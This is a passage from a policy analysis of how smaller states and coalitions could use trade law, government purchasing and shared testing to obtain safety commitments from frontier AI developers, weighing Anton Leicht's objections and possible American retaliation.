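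A state's threat to stop using a foreign developer's models is stronger when the alternatives are good. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports British and American tests of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July. In a 32-step exercise on a simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. It finished the exercise in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models finished in six or seven. On a benchmark of 41 browser flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so about 20 times.

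For cyber defence, then, switching would have meant a real loss, but many other jobs don't need the best model. A water company's chatbot could probably run on Kimi K3 without its customers noticing, and nobody can remotely switch off a copy the company has downloaded. The supply of future versions is less certain. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht asks whether Chinese companies will keep releasing their best models once other countries rely on them.

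Leicht also calls a complete cut-off a nuclear option that would do lasting damage to the exporting country's credibility and its companies' finances. The June interruption has not had that effect on Anthropic. DW put the company's earnings at nearly $47 billion a year in June, and its revenue kept growing quickly in the following months. But the interruption lasted less than three weeks and affected only two models. A longer one, or one aimed at a single country, might do more harm.

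The US administration may not mind losing some customers. Leicht told Axios that no other country, including China, is close enough in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider. Worried buyers also mostly want security of supply, such as guaranteed access or local hosting, which a developer could offer without improving its safety tests. Anthropic's plan to run its models on servers in Singapore fits that demand, but it would not have helped in June, when the order applied to foreign users wherever the servers were.

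### What trade agreements allow

Trade law restricts some of the conditions a government might attach to AI, though fewer than its critics sometimes suggest. The most relevant clauses cover source code, government purchasing and discrimination against American companies.

Singapore belongs to the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade pact among Pacific countries and Britain. Under Article 14.17, a member may not require access to the source code of another member's software as a condition of selling or using it. The ban covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. Companies can still agree to share code in a commercial contract, and a government can still require changes to the code to comply with a lawful regulation. Chapter 14 doesn't apply to government procurement.

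The United States never joined the pact, so an American developer cannot use it to protect software that its American parent company owns. Singapore's 2020 digital agreement with Australia has a similar ban on demanding source code, but lets a regulator obtain code for a specific investigation. India accepted a source-code clause in its 2025 trade agreement with Britain. Japan made a similar commitment to the United States in 2019, which also protects algorithms expressed in the code.

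None of these clauses clearly covers a model's parameters, which are learned numbers rather than instructions a programmer wrote. A developer would no doubt argue that parameters deserve the same protection. Test results, incident reports and notice of a new version don't involve source code, so a state can ask for them. A tester can also measure how a model answers in Tamil without seeing any code.

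The main limit on government purchases is the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement. Article IV requires a member to treat suppliers from other members no less favourably than its own. Article X forbids technical specifications that create unnecessary obstacles to trade. A member may depart from these rules where necessary to protect public safety or human health, provided it does not use the exception as a pretext for discrimination.

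Singapore has been a party to the WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement since 1997. India is only an observer, and none of the Gulf monarchies has joined, although Bahrain and Oman accepted procurement obligations in their bilateral agreements with the United States. India and the United Arab Emirates are therefore freer to favour local suppliers. Singapore can still require safety tests, as long as it applies the same requirement to Singaporean companies as to foreign ones such as Anthropic or Mistral.

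| Condition | Source-code clauses | WTO procurement agreement, where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the rate of unsafe answers in each language | No conflict | Allowed if every bidder must do it |
| Give notice before replacing a model | No conflict | Allowed if every bidder must do it |
| Let a testing institute question the model | No conflict | Allowed if the test is relevant to the purchase |
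| Hand over source code before any sale | Banned for mass-market software from partner countries | The source-code ban usually exempts purchasing, but the demand must still be necessary |
| Buy only from local developers | Not covered | Banned for contracts the agreement covers |

Recent American trade deals go further because they specifically protect American companies. Malaysia signed an agreement in October 2025 promising not to make American companies hand over source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business. Korea and the United States said in a joint fact sheet in November 2025 that digital rules should not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them. India agreed in a February 2026 joint statement to address "discriminatory or burdensome" digital trade practices and to negotiate fuller rules later.

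"Burdensome" is a much vaguer test than discrimination. A rule can treat every company alike and still burden the American ones most, because they are the largest. In spring 2026, for example, the compute threshold in Korea's AI law seemed to cover only American models. A Korean official would say that the threshold is based on risk and would also cover a Korean model that crossed it, but an American negotiator could say that Korea had written the law to target foreign companies.

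### American threats against foreign technology rules

The American government has often objected to foreign social media rules and digital taxes. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. That month President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs over foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations. In August he also threatened to restrict exports of American chips.

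Companies help to choose the targets of US trade pressure through trade associations such as the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which send the US Trade Representative lists of foreign digital rules for its annual report on trade barriers. Their objection to these rules has some merit, because dozens of countries could each demand separate tests, local offices and confidential documents, and a small developer might be unable to afford them all. But the same process can turn a modest reporting duty into a trade dispute.

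Some threats have worked quickly. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies, and the Canadian government dropped it two days later. Brazil held out longer. When Trump imposed a 50 percent tariff on many Brazilian goods that summer, his reasons included court orders against American social networks and the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. The Brazilian courts kept their rules for platforms and convicted Bolsonaro anyway. In November the United States exempted coffee, beef and other foods from the tariff because they had become expensive for American shoppers.

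Home governments can also target individual officials. In December 2025 the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online platforms, from entering the country.

These disputes concerned taxes and speech, and no government has yet faced American tariffs for asking about the safety of an AI model. The US government might object less to safety tests, especially since it demanded some itself in June. A minister in Singapore or Abu Dhabi still has to consider the risk of tariffs, and may drop a rule out of caution long before the US government learns of it.

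### Leicht's case against leverage

In January 2026 Anton Leicht, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made a general case out of such doubts in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. He argues that AI safety advocates should stop using countries outside the United States and China to influence how frontier models are built, because he thinks the strategy fails, harms their cause, and uses up influence they need for work that could succeed.

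He first rejects the distinction between regulating development and regulating market entry, arguing that an entry rule regulates development if a company must change how it builds a model to enter an essential market. This is true of a demand to hold back a release, but the argument applies less to more modest conditions. It fits most existing rules poorly, because a deployer can satisfy them with a filter, a contract or better instructions.

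He next claims that developers can escape any rule that becomes too annoying by enlisting the American government. Canada's retreat and the European AI Office's difficulties in getting access to frontier models support this claim. But Italy and Korea got changes to privacy terms without a trade war, and Brazil made X obey its courts. Developers' alliance with Washington also looks less dependable than it did in January. In June the American government shut down Anthropic's best models, while the Pentagon's separate dispute with the company was still in the courts.

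Leicht also argues that foreign regulation works best when powerful people aren't paying attention to it. Officials can build a system quietly, as they did with European data protection, and companies get used to it before politicians object. AI is now far too prominent for that. He is probably right about quiet rule-making, but attention can also help regulators. The Medicare breach, for example, led Australia to propose its frontier AI law. Regulators will face a harder test if the law passes and a developer objects to independent checks.

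The claim that the strategy backfires has two parts. The first is that American politicians now associate AI safety with European-style regulation, so American safety advocates have to defend themselves against the charge of importing it. Leicht bases this on his own reading of Washington and offers little direct evidence. The Trump administration's June order and its agreement with Anthropic have since complicated the claim. Both came from worries about American security, and European rules don't seem to have made officials any less willing to act on those worries.

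A small country has limited influence over the United States, and its citizens may reasonably ask why it should use that influence to reduce risks to the whole world instead of securing chips, investment or lower tariffs. For example, if Singapore's negotiators, after the November chip rule, could get either licences for local data centres or a delay to the next frontier model, very few Singaporean voters would choose the delay.

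Leicht wants advocates to help these countries prepare for AI that they cannot control, for example by strengthening defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons, protecting workers from economic disruption, and negotiating better terms for importing frontier models. His warning about scarce staff is fair, since a small government may have only a few people who understand these systems. It applies less to a purchasing officer who adds a question to a tender, because that officer would not otherwise be negotiating chip licences.

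### Replies to Leicht

The strongest reply is that many conditions on deployment serve the buyer's own interest. A bank that asks how often an agent leaks customers' data is protecting those customers, and a ministry that retests a chatbot after an update is protecting citizens from false advice. Both can do this without believing in catastrophic risk or sacrificing the national interest for a global mission. If a developer improves the model for everyone as a result, other countries benefit at no extra cost to the buyer.

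These conditions overlap with Leicht's own recommendations in *Import Imperatives*, which proposes framework agreements between governments and developers, with guarantees for local companies and the ability to switch between suppliers. A contract that fixes a model's version, requires notice of changes and makes it easy to leave would protect a country against price rises and supply problems. The same clauses would also give its testers time to examine a new version before the public uses it. A government could therefore justify them to a finance minister who has no interest in AI safety.

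Developers' promises to the US government make some foreign requests easier to meet. Anthropic has already agreed to notify the government of significant ways around its safeguards and to share new safeguards for testing. Sending a shorter notice to Singapore or India would take little extra work, if US officials allowed it. The company might still refuse to share details that could help attackers, and US officials might want to be notified first.

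Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told DW that safety cannot depend on one company's goodwill in a given week. He was criticising the lack of clear American rules, but the point also applies to countries that rely on a foreign developer's voluntary promises. Even with better defences at home, those countries would not know whether the developer's next model is worse at refusing to help an attacker.

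The replies to Leicht's objection are weakest for the most ambitious demands, such as making tests for dangerous capabilities a condition of release. A state that demanded this would be asking a developer to change its plans worldwide, on behalf of people who mostly live in other countries, while depending on that developer's home government for chips. Even a well-written contract would not remove this dependence. It could require Anthropic to help a customer move to another model after a cut-off, but the Commerce Department would have no obligation under it to keep the first model running.

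## Acting together to form a larger market

A country that signs its own contract with a developer faces both the developer and the US government alone. If several countries make the same demand, the developer has more revenue to lose, and the US government must either retaliate against all of them or single one out.

### What changes when countries pool their demand

On the earlier estimates, Anthropic could expect to lose as little as $20 million a year by refusing a demand from Singapore. The eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), including Singapore, together produce about $4 trillion a year. By the same method, the expected loss from refusing all eleven is about $136 million, roughly twice the cost of delaying a global release by a week.

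A shared rule is also harder to avoid. If Malaysia has the same restrictions as Singapore, a multinational cannot get around them by signing its contract in Kuala Lumpur.

Acting together also makes it cheaper for a developer to comply. If ten countries each require their own $1 million set of tests, the developer pays $10 million, while one common set with a few local additions might cost $2 million. The developer also has less reason to fear setting a precedent, because the governments most likely to copy the demand have already agreed on its wording.

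But pooling does little to stop a developer from making a separate version, since it can treat the whole group as one region. Delaying a release by a week in ASEAN alone would cost Anthropic about $1.3 million, compared with $65 million worldwide. Language is an exception because, as in the earlier Tamil example, safety training can be cheaper than a filter, and a group can ask for it in several languages at once.

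### Why members are tempted to leave

Suppose five countries of equal size demand an independent test before every release. The test would be worth $30 million a year to each country and would cost the developer $130 million. If the developer refuses, it expects to lose $40 million a year for each country still in the group. It would therefore comply with five countries, where it would lose $200 million by refusing, or with four, where it would lose $160 million. It would refuse if only three remained, because it would then lose $120 million, which is less than the cost of the test.

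The developer therefore needs two countries to leave. It offers any country that drops the demand a research centre and early access to new models, together worth $50 million a year to that country. A country that leaves still benefits from the test as long as the other four keep demanding it.

| What the other four countries do | Value to a country that stays | Value to a country that leaves |
|---|---|---|
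| All four stay | $30 million | $80 million |
| One leaves | $30 million | $50 million |
| Two or more leave | Nothing | $50 million, if the offer is still open |

Leaving pays better in every case. If two countries accept, they gain $20 million each and the other three lose $30 million each. The developer avoids a $130 million cost by making concessions that may cost it very little, because it probably wanted a research centre in the region anyway.

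A member can also stay in the group but quietly waive the test for a company it wants to attract. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) argues that countries with reasons to undercut each other's commitments may need an outside body to monitor them. Monitoring could range from self-reporting, as in the Paris climate agreement, to audits of each country's rules and enforcement.

How tempted a member is to leave depends on what the group asks for. No developer would open a research centre to avoid $1 million of language tests, so a group that asks only for those is unlikely to lose members this way. Groups are least stable when they demand changes to how a company trains or releases its models. In the example, the group would hold together only if it made leaving cost a member more than $50 million a year.

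### Three ways to organise a group

| Design | Who tests | Who decides | Penalty | Already in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common test evidence | Laboratories or AI institutes that all members trust | Each country's own regulator | Whatever that regulator can impose | Mutual recognition of laboratories, and joint tests by AI institutes |
| Shared purchasing | The supplier, or a laboratory it pays | Each purchasing agency | Loss of public contracts in every member country | National guidelines and model clauses |
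| Certification of countries | National regulators check companies, and an international body audits the regulators | The international body | Other members restrict trade with the uncertified country | Nothing for AI, but similar systems for aviation, shipping and money laundering |

#### Test evidence that several regulators accept

A developer could have a model tested once and send the same report to every regulator in the group. Each regulator would still decide for itself whether to accept the model. A Malaysian bank supervisor might reject a model because it leaked customer data in 3 percent of test runs, while a Thai ministry approves the same model to answer questions about bus timetables.

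In other industries, national accreditation bodies already check that laboratories and certifiers are competent, and they recognise each other's work through arrangements run by the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses membership in one of these arrangements as an indicator of a country's capacity for cross-border AI enforcement. Singapore, India and the United Arab Emirates all have member bodies. But Singapore's accreditation for AI testers comes from the AI Verify Foundation, not its member body, so a foreign regulator would need a separate reason to trust it.

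*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes issuing two certificates under one standard, one for a company's management system and one for its product. The management certificate would be easier to share across borders because it doesn't depend on language or use. But it would reveal much less than the product certificate about how a model answers in a particular language, such as Thai.

A group of states would have to prevent developers from trying several testing laboratories and submitting only the best report. If five laboratories each had an independent 20 percent chance of missing a certain fault, a developer that tried all five would have a 67 percent chance of getting at least one report that missed it. The group could require developers to register each test in advance and disclose every result.

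It would also have to decide whether regulators may repeat a test. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which runs a certification system for electrical goods, forbids its members to do so. This ban saves manufacturers money and stops governments from using tests to harass foreign companies. It would suit AI models less well, because a model can change after its test and repeating a few hundred prompts costs little.

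Differences in how countries define general-purpose AI are a bigger obstacle. Schwab and colleagues found that 17 of their 20 jurisdictions define general-purpose AI or some type of it, and that 15 of the 17 rely on a written description. The EU and Korea add different compute thresholds. Singapore's framework applies to systems that generate content, so it covers a small image generator but not a highly capable model that generates none. Countries could negotiate a common threshold, but a written description has no comparable number to agree on, and each regulator has to judge whether a system fits it.

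The rules on loss of control differ just as much. Emirati ethics principles state that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people, New South Wales asks whether a system has limits on self-replication and a working off switch, and India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions. A laboratory can test an off switch but would struggle to certify that a system follows an ethical principle.

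Regulators could avoid much of this problem by naming the models they want tested. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) suggests that small coalitions can gain bargaining power from rules that differ in form but achieve equivalent results. The vagueness of existing rules may help, because most of the evaluation provisions that Schwab and colleagues found specify a type of test or check but set no pass mark. Few governments would therefore have to give up their own pass mark to adopt a common standard.

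#### Shared clauses and reciprocal purchasing

Governments could also put the same safety clause in all their AI contracts. A supplier that refused it would then lose public business in every participating country. Chatham House recommends harmonised procurement standards to give smaller states collective bargaining power.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes binding, reciprocal purchasing by Europe, Japan, South Korea and others. Each government would commit a fixed share of its spending in certain categories, such as robotics or telecommunications, for a fixed period. Japanese and Korean companies could compete for European contracts, and vice versa.

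To discourage members from leaving, the proposal would give them access to shared computing power, common models and each other's tenders only while they kept contributing. In the five-country example, a member whose companies earned $60 million a year in profit from the other members' public contracts would lose money by accepting the developer's $50 million offer. Major decisions would need a supermajority, so no single member could block them.

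Brookings contrasts two European projects. Airbus had a company responsible for delivering aircraft and customers with binding orders. Gaia-X, an attempt to build a European cloud system, had a standards association and little money, and never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. A joint declaration on AI safety clauses would be much more like Gaia-X unless the members also committed to spending money under those clauses.

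EU public authorities buy about 2 trillion euros of goods and services a year, but very little of that goes to frontier developers. If the share were the same as in the earlier hypothetical example, where a government spent 20 million of 50 billion dollars on frontier models, several developers would split about 800 million euros a year. That is still far more than any of the three markets discussed above could offer through government purchases alone.

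Brookings mainly wants to create customers for European and Asian industrial AI, and doesn't propose using the contracts to obtain safety tests from American developers. The two aims can conflict. According to Schwab and colleagues, Leicht distinguishes procurement conditions that require evidence from any supplier from those that favour domestic suppliers. He considers the second kind a step towards harmful protectionism. Schwab and colleagues found none of that kind in their sample. A group of states that used both kinds would find it harder to convince Washington that its safety clause was not a trade barrier.

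World Trade Organization procurement rules also limit such preferences. Brookings wants governments to use the rules' security exceptions aggressively, but to base their criteria on security, performance and reciprocity, not on nationality alone. The EU has so far only proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would add non-price criteria to public purchases of cloud and AI systems. Brookings doubts that the June 2026 draft would change many purchasing decisions.

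#### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries. National regulators would license and inspect companies on their territory, and the organisation would audit whether each country's rules and enforcement met a minimum standard. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.

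The idea comes from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries oversee their airlines but has little power to punish them. The US Federal Aviation Administration can ban a country's airlines from operating in the United States if the country's oversight is inadequate. China and the EU have related policies.

The strongest version of the proposal would make enforcement a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading freely with an uncertified country would lose its own certificate. Each country normally hopes that others will bear the cost of enforcing a rule, but under this version countries could avoid enforcing it only by refusing together. The penalty for leaving could easily exceed the $50 million in the example.

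The aviation comparison has a serious flaw, however, for states without a frontier developer. Aviation rules have force partly because the United States, with its huge market, enforces them against others. If the United States declined to join a similar system for AI, the members would have to ban American models and any goods made with them. Few companies could avoid such a ban, since even a furniture maker may have used an American chatbot to write its software or design a chair. Customs officers would have no practical way to detect this.

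The threat to withhold chips has the same weakness. The members would need the cooperation of the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, which control important parts of chip production. American rules also already apply to some equipment made abroad with American technology.

Trager and colleagues expected the leading AI states to regulate their own companies first and then want other countries to match them. The proposal makes sense under those conditions, and national inspection would also protect trade secrets. They suggest starting with a small group if a broad agreement takes too long. A small group without the United States could use certification to check that its members were applying a shared rule, but it could not realistically impose the trade ban on the United States.

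### The EU's Code as a ready-made requirement

A group of states could save years of negotiation by borrowing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. According to the OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026), the Code turns the AI Act's duties for developers into specific measures on transparency, copyright, risk assessment, safety testing and incident reporting. It covers dangerous capabilities that an ordinary ministry could not test for, such as helping someone make biological weapons.

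Signing is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had all signed by August 2025. Promising the same measures to a buyer in Jakarta would therefore add little to what they already do. A purchasing clause could require the supplier to show that the developer follows the safety chapter, will give the buyer the relevant documents, and will warn the buyer whenever it reports a serious incident to the European AI Office. If the Office found a breach, the buyer could end the contract without having to prove the breach.

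Such a clause would let buyers outside the EU enforce the promise. The European Commission accepts the Code as a way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, but that gives an Indonesian ministry no claim against them. Developers might still refuse to share their full safety reports, which could show attackers where the safeguards are weak.

How much of the Code applies outside Europe depends on the chapter. Signatories keep documentation for the models they distribute within the EU, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, so a model that a company withholds from Europe might have no documentation. The safety framework is broader and covers all the models that a signatory is developing, selling or using, according to the law firm Kennedys. This supports Iradukunda's view that the Code works on the model itself.

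Buyers would also inherit the Code's weaknesses. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that includes AI companies, wants more detail on external evaluations. Schwab and colleagues note that the EU has given up its power to make such codes generally valid and that, according to Iradukunda, the AI Office has too few staff for its task. If the EU later weakened the Code under American pressure, every contract that referred to the latest version would weaken too. Buyers could avoid this by naming the 2025 version.

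A rule of buying only from the Code's signatories would also exclude some useful alternatives. Meta refused to sign, and the main signatories so far have been American and European. A government that followed the rule could not use Chinese open-weight models, and would depend even more on the American companies it wanted to influence. It could instead accept equivalent test results from a laboratory, since anyone can test a model that is free to download.

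Iradukunda suggests that a country could also draw on the EU AI Office's enforcement powers by recording serious incidents under the Code's harm categories and sending them to the Office. The Office would decide which cases mattered, though, and might put European complaints first. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) predicts that the Code will have a global impact but acknowledges strong disagreement about how far other countries will copy EU rules on AI.

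### Which countries could form a group

The table uses the same method and assumptions as the single-market estimates, and its figures are just as uncertain. It includes the EU for comparison.

| Group | Yearly output | Share of Anthropic's revenue | Expected yearly loss if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Gulf states | $2.2 trillion | 1.1% | $75 million |
| ASEAN | $4 trillion | 2% | $136 million |
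| India, Japan, South Korea and Australia | $12 trillion | 6% | $410 million |
| EU | $21 trillion | 10% | $710 million |

The Gulf states have the smallest market, but they have bought medicines jointly since the late 1970s, so they already have experience with shared tenders. Chatham House expects small groups to coordinate more easily than large ones, and suggests that Gulf states could pool their energy resources to build computing infrastructure.

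The Gulf states are also rivals. Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Bahrain cut ties with Qatar from 2017 to 2021. Since 2024, Saudi government agencies have generally refused contracts to foreign companies whose regional headquarters are outside the kingdom, which threatened Dubai's position as the usual location for those headquarters. Hundreds of companies have since obtained licences for Saudi headquarters. Their response is good evidence that purchasing conditions can influence multinationals, but Saudi Arabia used the rule to take business from a neighbour.

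ASEAN has had a common guide to AI governance since 2024, but it is voluntary, and the organisation usually decides by consensus. Three members blocked Grok in quick succession, which must have worried xAI more than a single block would have, but each government then decided separately when to restore access. If they had agreed on one test and refused to lift any block until Grok passed it, they might have obtained more than written promises.

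A group led by India and other large importers would have the most commercial weight. By the earlier calculation, a developer would accept a four-week global delay to keep about 4 percent of its revenue, and India, Japan, Korea and Australia might together supply 6 percent. But their rules differ widely. Schwab and colleagues consider the gap between Korea's law and Japan's voluntary approach as wide as that between either of them and the EU. India has only guidelines, and Australia is still drafting its law.

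Incident reporting would be the easiest place for these four to start, because each already has at least one provision on it. Their deadlines and triggers differ, but they could adopt the OECD's common reporting framework, which has 29 criteria, as a single form. A developer would fill it in once and send it to all four. In the Gulf, at least the Emirates would have to start from nothing, because Schwab and colleagues found no duty there to report serious AI incidents.

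### Whether such a group would hold together

Sceptics can point out that these countries want different things. A joint demand could jeopardise the American models and investment that the Emirates have bargained for. Chatham House describes Singapore and Japan as hedging by using several suppliers. Such a state values its freedom to switch and may not want to tie itself to a group's decisions.

Four of the five countries that the new American chip rule names are ASEAN members, which gives them a strong common interest. Yet Singapore's first public response was to explore access for its own companies. If the United States offers exemptions one country at a time, each government will hesitate to join a demand that might annoy the officials deciding on its exemption.

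American pressure could also be more direct. According to Brookings, Washington might respond to a coalition with licence conditions on chips, stricter terms in cloud contracts, tariffs on semiconductors or hints about military cooperation. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains whose signatories include Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Emirates. Under the draft, members cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording doesn't mention China and could cover a purchasing coalition. It isn't publicly known whether the State Department sent the letter.

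There is also some contrary evidence. In September 2026, Singapore joined more than 20 countries in supporting a call by the leaders of Finland and Norway for control of frontier AI. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) reports a speech that month by Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Singapore. Tan proposed that countries agree on how to measure dangerous capabilities, when a result should trigger extra safeguards, and how governments should share information about serious incidents. He did not want every country to regulate AI in the same way.

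This is close to the design based on common test evidence, and it would suit a small country that can't impose such rules alone. But Tan named no penalty for a developer that refuses, and he also said Singapore should become "exceptionally good" at turning AI into economic value. A government with that ambition will be reluctant to give up a leading model for the sake of a coalition.

Tan gives a more encouraging example from finance. Ant International, Mastercard and Visa compete, but they are working with the Monetary Authority of Singapore on common ways to identify AI agents that make payments. They have a commercial reason to cooperate because an agent that only one network recognises is less useful. Developers would have a similar reason to support a common safety test if they would otherwise have to pass ten different ones.

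Countries have also completed large agreements without the United States. After it withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership in 2017, the other eleven members signed a revised version, the CPTPP, in 2018. They faced no serious retaliation, although the agreement imposed no requirements on American companies.

The risk of retaliation depends on who belongs to the group as well as its size. Japan and South Korea supply memory chips, wafers and production equipment that American AI companies need. Brookings advises against threatening to withhold these supplies, because that would invite the confrontation the group wants to avoid. But it says mutual dependence gives both sides a reason for restraint. A group that included both countries would therefore be harder to punish than one made up only of Gulf or Southeast Asian states.
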